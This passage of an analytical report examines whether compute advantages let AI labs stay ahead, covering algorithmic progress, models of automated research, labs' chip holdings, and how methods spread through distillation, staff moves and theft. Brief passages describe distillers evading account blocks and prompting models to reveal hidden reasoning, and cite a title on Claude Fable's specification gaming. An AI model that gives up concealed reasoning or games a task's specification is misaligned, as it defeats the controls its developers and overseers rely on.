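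Patel and Han's experiment supports this view at small scale. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gap may be smaller for frontier models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text and need far more of it. The experiment also used only public recipes and datasets, so it doesn't show how much any lab gains from private ones.

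In other ways, the developer effect may understate what a lab knows. Patel and Han argue that model research was probably valuable mainly because it made much larger training runs possible, since runs tend to fail or become too slow as they grow. A lab that can train reliably on hundreds of thousands of chips has knowledge that a newcomer with the same chips may lack, but in the equation the result would count as an effect of compute.

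The equation could also miss a private method that gave a developer only a brief lead. It estimates one effect per developer for the whole two and a half years, so a method that put a developer ahead for six months would show up largely as a model effect. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in performance, and model effects account for 47%. Developer effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the sample includes. Model effects also include specialization, fine-tuning choices and chance, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the 47% comes from private methods.

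### Does the result depend on one test and on guesses about compute?

OpenAI and other closed developers rarely publish enough to calculate their training compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, which they acknowledge are quite uncertain. An error in these estimates could change the frontier result a lot. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, and the coefficients stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model effect would rise from −1.3 to −0.5.

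Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models. The best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, and compute contributed 1.5 to its improvement over Llama 2, compared with 0.7 from shared progress. Compute was still the largest factor, but its contribution was about twice that of shared progress, down from four times in the original analysis.

On a second test, the difficult mathematics problems of MATH Level 5, shared progress was worth an 11-fold gain, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer grew to 186-fold. Compute still explained about three quarters of frontier performance. The larger gaps suggest that some developers worked specifically on mathematics, so private methods may matter more in areas a lab has chosen to target.

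### Changes since March 2025

The sample ends before reinforcement learning became so important to frontier models and before AI systems did much of the research. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, which use extra inference compute to work through a problem before they answer, because the data didn't record that compute. Adding them made frontier progress appear less dependent on scale, although compute remained the largest factor. On some tests, early reasoning models gained about as much as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute, according to work that Epoch AI cites. OpenAI released the first such model, so for a while it had an advantage that the main analysis leaves out.

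Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes the reduction to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. A study of more recent models might therefore find that compute, or at least pre-training compute, explains less of the lead.

The labs' current ranking doesn't closely follow their compute. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. The next score listed was also OpenAI's, although Google DeepMind probably had about a third more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic's model led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

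Private methods could explain why Anthropic does so well with less compute, but so could other factors. Total compute includes chips that serve customers, and Anthropic may devote a larger share of its chips to research and development than OpenAI does. Anthropic may also have narrowed the compute gap during 2026, since its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Even if better methods were the whole explanation, they would only need to be about 1.5 times as efficient as OpenAI's to offset its advantage in chips at the end of 2025. If methods become three times as efficient each year, that advantage in efficiency equals a lead of a little over four months.

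## Does automated research make compute worth more?

A lab with more chips than its rivals can run more experiments, but so far it has also needed people to think of them, write the code and interpret the results. If AI systems take over that work, the same chips can run those systems too. A lead in compute then gives a lab more research labour as well as more experiments, so it should be worth more than it is today. How much more depends on how well labour and experiments can replace each other, and on how unequal the labs' compute is.

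### Labour and experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as production from two inputs. One is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking, planning and coding, whether people or AI systems do it. The other is experiment compute. They combine the two with a formula that economists use for many kinds of production, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

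F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort, the combined input into finding better algorithms
- K is experiment compute
- L is cognitive labour
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces the other

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a lab minimizing its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ%. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, and a lab with few chips can largely make up for the shortage with more thought, for example by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers mostly wait for results. When σ equals 1, the formula reduces to the simpler Cobb–Douglas form, F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

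### Ten times the compute

Suppose labs A and B employ equal numbers of equally good researchers, but A has ten times as much experiment compute. If the inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5), the elasticity is 1, and each of B's inputs counts as 1, then B's research effort is 1 and A's is 10^0.5 × 1^0.5, or about 3.2.

If AI systems do all the labour and each lab runs them on its own compute, lab A can run ten times as many as lab B. Both of A's inputs are then ten times as large as B's, so its research effort is 10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10 times as large. Doubling a lab's compute therefore doubles its research effort, whereas with human researchers it raised effort by 41%.

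The elasticity σ matters a lot with human researchers but makes no difference in the automated case. The CES function has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies effort by ten for any σ and any γ.

| Elasticity (σ) | A's effort relative to B's, human researchers | A's effort relative to B's, AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 10 |
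| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 10 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 10 |

These figures assume that B starts with its researchers and compute in balance. If both labs instead have more researchers than their compute can support, A's research effort is already close to ten times B's before any automation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its forecast on that assumption, so compute rather than labour limits algorithmic progress. Automation therefore makes a compute lead more valuable only to the extent that labs are short of researchers now.

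The example also assumes that the labs' models are equally good researchers. If B's systems did twice as much research per chip, A's lead in labour would shrink to 5 to 1 and its lead in effort to about 7 to 1. To match A's effort through better AI labour alone, B would need systems that did 100 times as much research per chip. A gap that large between frontier labs seems unlikely, since Mertens and colleagues estimate that the leading American developers are within a factor of two to seven of one another.

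Smaller differences could still matter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent work per unit of compute therefore grew about 1.8-fold, so a lab that missed those gains would need about 1.8 times the compute to run the same AI workforce.

Constant returns are probably too generous an assumption as well. Extra chips mostly add AI researchers rather than speed them up, and researchers working in parallel duplicate work or wait for one another's results. Whitfill and Wu account for this by modeling the pace of algorithmic progress as proportional to F^λ, where λ is at most 1 and falls as parallel work wastes more effort. With λ = 0.5, A's research goes 1.8 times as fast as B's when people do it and 3.2 times as fast when AI does.

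### While people still do some of the work

AI systems do only part of the research today, and how quickly A's advantage grows from 3.2 towards 10 depends on which part they do. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can replace a human researcher at every task, so that a lab's labour is its staff plus its AI researchers. If B's staff and its AI researchers each do 1 unit of work, B has 2 units of labour. A has the same staff and ten times as many AI researchers, so it has 11. A's effort is then about 7.4 times B's, so A gains most of the extra value of its chips quite early.

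Tadepalli assumes instead that research consists of many tasks that complement one another, and that only people can do some of them. The share that requires people gradually shrinks as models improve. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and B's AI systems supply 100 times as much labour as its staff. If A has ten times as much AI labour as B, its total labour is only 1.7 times B's, because both labs have the same number of people doing the tasks that AI can't.

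Tadepalli leaves experiment compute out of the model. If we add it and assume A has ten times as much as B, A's effort is about 4.1 times B's, not far above the 3.2 times for purely human labs. Today's labs look more like this second case, since people still set the priorities and judge the results. If so, compute will gain much of its extra value only when AI takes over the last human tasks.

### Estimates of the elasticity

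Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, before AI contributed much to research. They compared the price of labour relative to compute with each lab's compute per employee. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and labs' compute per employee rose proportionally more than the relative price of labour. They estimated σ at 2.58, well inside the range for substitutes.

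This version treats a given amount of compute as equally useful for research in every year. But frontier models grew enormously, and an experiment that reveals something about a large model may have to be large itself. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

E = x × K / T

T is the compute the lab uses to train its models, and x measures how well the lab can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity, σ, is now −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

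Both versions describe the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. The first version counts units of compute, which were getting cheaper relative to researchers, so labs appear to have replaced labour with a cheaper input. The second counts near-frontier experiments, which were getting more expensive relative to researchers. Labs spent a growing share on them anyway, which suggests that labs couldn't do without these experiments.

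The second estimate's close fit to the data is only weak support for it. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps K/T constant, and therefore the number of experiments too. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

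The one-third ratio is doubtful. The later figures from Denain and Wu would put OpenAI's ratio of other research to final training at about nine to one in the same year, though the earlier report may have counted more than final runs as training.

The first estimate is not very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and below 1, to 0.89, when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. For DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, it is 2.30. The method also assumes that labs buy the cheapest mix of labour and compute, which may not hold for companies growing this quickly that can't always get the chips they want.

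Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The two versions differ on whether the need for experiment compute rises as training runs grow, and they point out that nobody knows whether it does. Ideally, a lab would randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute and measure their progress. A cheaper test would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

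The choice between the versions matters even after full automation. If A spends its extra compute on a model ten times as large as B's, each of its near-frontier experiments takes ten times as much compute, so A can run no more of them than B can. If the elasticity is near zero, A's ten-to-one lead in AI labour adds nothing to its research effort. A has a larger model to sell, but it doesn't find new algorithms any faster than B. A regains its full ten-to-one research advantage if it keeps its models about the same size as B's.

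### How much faster must researchers work?

Anthropic's recent acceleration is another clue about the elasticity. If AI caused most of the doubling in pace that METR found, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra derived the figure of about ten times in November 2026 as follows.

AI labour speeds up only the algorithmic part of growth in effective compute. If algorithms and training compute had contributed equally to that growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate, because training compute would still grow at its old rate. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

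Finding those algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes the Cobb–Douglas form with roughly equal weights, in which labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up if experiment compute stays on its old path. Doubling or tripling the pace therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times, though Cotra stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower. Ten times the labour here means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, which is worth more than a team ten times as large.

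The calculation is sensitive to the elasticity. To make algorithms improve three times as fast with fixed compute and equal weights, labour has to rise about 6-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, 9-fold at 1 and about 26-fold at 0.7. Below roughly 0.6, no amount of labour is enough. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that, with unlimited labour and fixed compute, software progress could go at most twice as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, 4 times as fast at 0.67 and 32 times as fast at 0.83.

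If AI labour has made Anthropic's algorithms improve two to three times as fast, an elasticity near zero is hard to defend, at least at today's scale. This is not strong evidence, because METR has not published its reasons for crediting AI, and additional experiment compute could explain part of the acceleration.

### More knowledge from smaller experiments

Automated researchers may also learn to get the same knowledge from less compute. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought abundant AI labour could probably get much more insight out of limited compute. AI systems could design better experiments, remove subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and test ideas at smaller scales. They could also work on improvements that need no large experiments, such as scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model. The researchers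 guessed that progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast, though the time experiments take would still limit it.

In Whitfill and Wu's notation, this is a rise in x. It would ease the shortage of experiments at every lab but wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap between labs. If A and B both learn to test ideas at a tenth of the former size, each can run ten times as many tests as before, and A can still run ten times as many as B.

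The gap would narrow if B learned more of this than A did. Labs with little compute have a stronger reason to use it efficiently, and some have done so. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close behind OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. The gap would also narrow if extra experiments eventually stopped helping. Once tests that use little compute can answer most questions, a shortage of good ideas or the time a run takes may limit progress, and A's extra chips would help little.

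Small tests may miss valuable ideas whose benefits appear only at large scale. A lab with more compute can also run more AI researchers to look for ways to experiment with less compute, and can use what it saves for a larger final training run. More efficient experiments are therefore a good reason to doubt that a shortage of compute will stop progress, but a weaker reason to expect small labs to keep up with large ones.

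### How labs divide their compute

A lab's total compute overstates what it has for research, because customers use a large part of it.

| Lab and period | Research and development | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% ($4.1 billion) | About 40% ($2.7 billion) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than two thirds | Less than a third |

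The 2026 figures come from Downing's report on the IPO filing. Epoch AI derived its 2025 figures for Anthropic from press reports of the company's projections, so the apparent rise in the research share may partly reflect different accounting.

Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, according to the most recent estimate of how a frontier lab divides it. If that share held in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute; experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models used about 45%; and customers used the other half. None of these figures measures the compute used to run AIs that do research, which would have to grow if automation went much further.

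All these uses need the same chips. Anthropic schedules training around peak customer demand to reduce costs, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). As AI researchers improve, they will compete with paying customers for chips at all hours. A lab with a popular product may then have to choose between revenue this quarter and a better model next year, although the revenue also helps it get more chips.

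### How unequal the labs are

Epoch AI estimated, in H100-equivalents, how much compute five American labs were using in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this unit by comparing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100.

| Lab | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
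| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Even the first and the fifth differ by only about 2.8 to 1 in compute. In the Cobb–Douglas example, with equal numbers of researchers, that would make research effort differ by 1.7 to 1 if people do the labour and by 2.8 to 1 if AI does it. With a parallelisation penalty of λ = 0.5, research speed would differ by 1.3 to 1 and 1.7 to 1, respectively.

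The leading labs are even closer to each other. Applying each company's 2025 research share to its year-end chips gives OpenAI about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic about 720,000, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. The estimates are uncertain enough that Anthropic could easily have more. Automation could therefore make each chip more valuable without giving any of the top labs a decisive advantage over the others.

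Smaller companies face a much wider gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax did over roughly comparable years. Smaller companies have been able to make up for some of this with skilled people. If AI does the research, skilled people will make up for less of the gap, because the larger lab can run far more AI researchers of the same quality.

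The labs' present shares could also change quickly, because most chips belong to someone else. The cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs above used less than half of the total. Google alone owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, nearly three times what OpenAI used, but DeepMind probably had less than half of them. If chips became worth more in research than in Google's other businesses, Google could give DeepMind a large lead using chips it already owns.

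Labs can also rent compute to one another. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to let Anthropic use its entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of xAI's total at the end of 2025 and a quarter of Anthropic's. A lab that can't use its chips as profitably as a rival may prefer to rent them out, so a lead in compute partly depends on who can pay for it.

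OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario in which the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, neither could grow much faster than chip production except by taking compute from the other.

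By May 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by around 30% that year, a sign of scarcity. Epoch AI thinks the two labs' demand was the most likely cause. The increase is direct evidence that compute has become more valuable, but it doesn't show how much automated research contributed, because much of the demand came from customers using AI for coding and other agent work.

### Nine to one

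The widest gap in compute is between countries. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the US has about 9 times as much AI compute as China but is only a few months ahead in research. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of compute at 77% and the Chinese share at 12%, or about 6.4 to 1. The gap may have grown since, or the two estimates may count different things.

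Parrack argues that compute is the advantage that matters, because it can run more AI researchers and more experiments as AI improves. The United States could therefore slow its frontier research to make it safer without falling behind. It could match China's research with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and running AI workers across the economy. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which China puts into research. The United States could match that half unit and have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times as much as China.

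The advantage in research speed is smaller than these ratios. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. These numbers imply a λ of about 0.5. At the same λ, even a single American project with nine times China's compute would do research only about three times as fast.

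But American labs don't pool their compute, and Parrack considers the possibility that China would. By RAND's figures, a Chinese project that pooled all of the country's compute would have had about as much as OpenAI, which used 10% to 15% of the world's total at the end of 2025. The American advantage in research speed could then disappear, although the United States would still have far more compute for running AI workers.

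Chinese labs could also gain the most from learning to experiment with less compute. RAND notes that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China probably has enough compute for training runs of that size too, and its compute shortage is more likely to limit how many approaches its labs can try and how widely they can deploy the results.

Parrack concedes that the American research lead is worth little if China can steal model weights, copy algorithmic secrets or train its models on the outputs of American ones. But copying would not remove the compute gap, because a copied model still needs chips to run. If copying gave Chinese labs equally good AI researchers, the difference in research speed would depend mainly on how many AI researchers and experiments each side could run.

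## How do algorithms reach rivals, and can a lab stop it?

A lab's private methods can reach its rivals through publications, departing researchers, public hints, the outputs of its own models, and theft. Rivals may also find the same methods themselves. A lab can partly close most of these channels, but it usually gives up some revenue or speed to do so.

### Publication and open weights

When a lab publishes an idea, all its competitors can use it, including those with more compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab with far fewer chips than OpenAI, developed and published a way to reduce the memory a running model needs (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute (GRPO). The largest labs still follow the academic literature, as Epoch AI points out, so publication doesn't particularly favor labs that are behind.

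An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model but much less information about how to make the next one. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, whose makers also release the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included its data recipe. If better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress, this is a large omission.

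Companies can stop releasing open models whenever they like, and several have changed their minds about doing so. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later reportedly planned a closed release for its next generation, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba releases most of its models openly but keeps the best ones closed. Baidu moved toward open releases after DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model, R1.

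Automation should let rivals use published algorithms sooner, since AI agents can implement and test a new paper faster than people can. That also gives labs a stronger reason to publish less. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that it already sees reason to keep some of its methods private.

### Researchers who change jobs

A researcher who moves to another lab brings knowledge that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed. The new employer gets this knowledge almost immediately, though rebuilding a method from memory takes longer.

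Researchers move both to and from the leading labs. Some have left OpenAI for Mistral, a French lab with much less compute, but the richest labs also hire from smaller ones and from universities. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI estimates that the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for local prices. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. On balance, these moves may help the leading labs more than their followers.

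Automation would reduce leaks through departing researchers if labs came to need fewer people. If a tenth of researchers leave each year, a lab with 1,000 loses 100 and a lab with 200 loses 20. Leaks might not shrink fivefold, because each person in a small team probably knows more of the whole research program. A rival's AI systems could also turn a half-remembered idea into a working method more quickly. Labs have not yet reached the point of needing fewer people, and hiring may have contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration.

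### Rebuilding a method from public hints

Rivals can sometimes reconstruct a method from a demonstration and a few details. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew the broad design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. A small academic team still built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used about half as much training compute.

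Reasoning models spread faster. Several labs produced their own within months of OpenAI announcing the first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is ten times that. An Epoch AI writer also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Even if that is true, OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would put Anthropic more than two weeks behind.

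The most useful hint may be just that an approach works. A rival that knows this can put far more effort into an approach it would otherwise have considered a gamble. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did.

Once a lab sells a product with an obviously new ability, it can hardly stop rivals from trying to reconstruct the method, though it can delay the announcement. Automated researchers would make reconstruction faster, because a rival could test many guesses about the method at once. The rival would still need enough compute to run those tests, followed by a final training run that might take three months.

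### Distillation

Distillation transfers a model's abilities to another model without revealing the methods that produced them. In the original technique, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token (a word or word fragment). Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities, so they train on the teacher's written answers instead, which the industry also calls distillation.

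DeepSeek provided some of the best public evidence by distilling R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The table shows their scores on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and one science test (GPQA). Sizes count only the parameters that a model uses for each token.

| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
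| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

According to Epoch AI, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest student model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but lost more than half on the other two tests.

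Results from broader sets of tests suggest a several-fold saving. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on its contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

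The technique needs little data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. The exchanges may have been shorter, but at 1,000 tokens each they would still total 10 billion, about 2.5 times what DeepSeek used.

A follower that uses distillation still has to build reinforcement learning tasks and pay for the training runs itself. Lambert argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually takes this kind of training at large scale.

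### Can a lab block distillation?

American labs say that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a large scale. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, it was accusing seven Chinese labs. It attributed one campaign, with 151 million exchanges aimed at Claude's reasoning, to Alibaba (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

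*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It states that distillation substantially shortened their development time and reduced their costs.

Claims about the volume of copying seem well supported, since the labs can see the traffic on their own systems. The effect of that copying is much less certain. The accusers have commercial or political reasons to stress it, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Some researchers look for words and phrases that one model overuses and another seems to have inherited. This method suggests that DeepSeek switched from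 training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. But people have also suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's, so the method may not be reliable.

Labs can ban the practice in their terms of use, refuse customers from certain countries, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. The agencies describe ways around each defense. Chinese companies buy access through resellers called "transfer stations" and through services that remove information about the user. Their software switches to another route when a lab blocks one, and checks whether the lab has degraded the answers. They also prompt models to reveal reasoning the lab meant to hide.

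Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks direct extraction may be simple enough to stop, but that it will be much harder to stop followers from buying other people's conversations. An ordinary customer has a real conversation with Claude, and the follower buys the transcript afterwards. A lab could stop this completely only by selling to far fewer people.

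Automation makes distillation more valuable to followers. If a released model can do research, its outputs include examples of how to plan an experiment, fix a failed run and interpret the result. A student model that learned these skills would be a better automated researcher, though it wouldn't have the teacher model's training recipe.

### Theft

A thief who copies a lab's weights gets the whole model, and one who copies its code may also learn how the model was trained. In July 2026 the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employee accounts. It reached the company's internal code and submitted a harmless change as proof. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that a government's hackers could do this easily, and that if they stole a superhuman automated researcher, the American lead would disappear.

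The break-in is good evidence that a capable attacker could have taken some of OpenAI's methods. It is weaker evidence that one could have taken model weights, because these are large files that a lab can guard more closely than code its staff use every day.

Automating research gives intruders more to steal, because they can copy the files of an AI that does research but not what human researchers know. AI also helps attackers (Hacktron's team used Claude), though defenders can use it too.

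Better security slows a lab down. Anthropic delayed pre-training a recent model to allow time for more security, a spokesperson told Axios (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

### Independent discovery

Automated research probably speeds up independent discovery more than any other channel, because a rival can try many more ideas and its AI systems may tend to generate the same ones as the leading lab's.

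*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* gives a small example from the CIFAR speedrun, a public contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. In four of five runs, Claude Fable came up with some form of progressive resizing, which starts training on smaller images so the early steps take less compute. No entry in the contest's public record had used this technique.

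If a model produces the same idea in four runs out of five, a lab that found the idea this way could not expect to keep it to itself for long, because any competitor with access to the model could ask the same question. But progressive resizing was already common in contests on ImageNet, a larger image dataset, so Fable may have reproduced it from its training data instead of inventing it. Progressive resizing also takes little compute to test. Most rivals would find it harder to rediscover an idea that helps only in very large training runs.

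### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether these channels could let a lab with a tenth of the frontier's compute keep up. It considered three strategies: finding better algorithms than the leaders, copying the leaders' algorithms, and using the leaders' models. Each would close the gap only if it helped the smaller lab more than the larger one.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller labs will find better algorithms first, because large labs can run more experiments and hire more of the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (the formulas that predict how performance improves with compute). Smaller labs do have a reason to try risky ideas that save compute, since they are short of chips, and they lose less from a failed experiment than a lab with much larger training runs would.

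Copying helps, but probably not by a factor of ten. If a follower learned a method on the day a new model came out, it would still need months to train its own version, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Even with copying, MiniMax and Z.ai have had to pay for many experiments of their own. Economists have measured how much firms in other industries benefit from each other's research, and one estimate is that when firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. This estimate isn't directly comparable, but it doesn't suggest an effect large enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

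Distillation favors the follower most clearly, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. If distillation made the follower's compute four times as effective, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. By Mertens and colleagues' equation, when the follower scores 50%, the leader would then score about 58%, compared with 69% without distillation.

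The conclusion seems reasonable for a model's full range of abilities, though the evidence for "several-fold" is thin. A follower that cares about only one area, such as mathematics, could save much more. Epoch AI also warned that leaders would increasingly use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. It described that effect as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, but METR later found that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which makes the warning more important.

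### The fast follower

A released model may help a rival even if the rival copies nothing from it. Whitfill challenges the common view that AI-driven research will secure the leader's position. Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6, which helps to build GPT-7, which helps to build GPT-8. A rival could then use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. If the research for each had cost $20 billion, the rival would save $40 billion minus the price of access.

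The competitor could use GPT-8 but would not know how OpenAI trained it. It would first have to work out methods about as good as those behind GPT-8, and then improve on them. GPT-8 could make this much quicker than it was for OpenAI, but OpenAI would also be using GPT-8, and would have started earlier. To take the lead, the competitor would have to make better use of the same model, perhaps by having more chips.

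A follower can still hurt the leader without overtaking it. If it can stay a few months behind at a fraction of the research cost, it can charge less, and the leader may never earn back what it spent on the earlier steps. The argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that followers threaten the leader's profit than for the claim that they will overtake it.

People who replied to Whitfill suggested that a lab could keep its best general models for itself and sell weaker models, narrow models, or products made with AI. They also suggested limiting how much outsiders can use a model, which would work if automated research takes a lot of inference compute. One reply added that someone might steal the weights anyway.

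### What labs keep back

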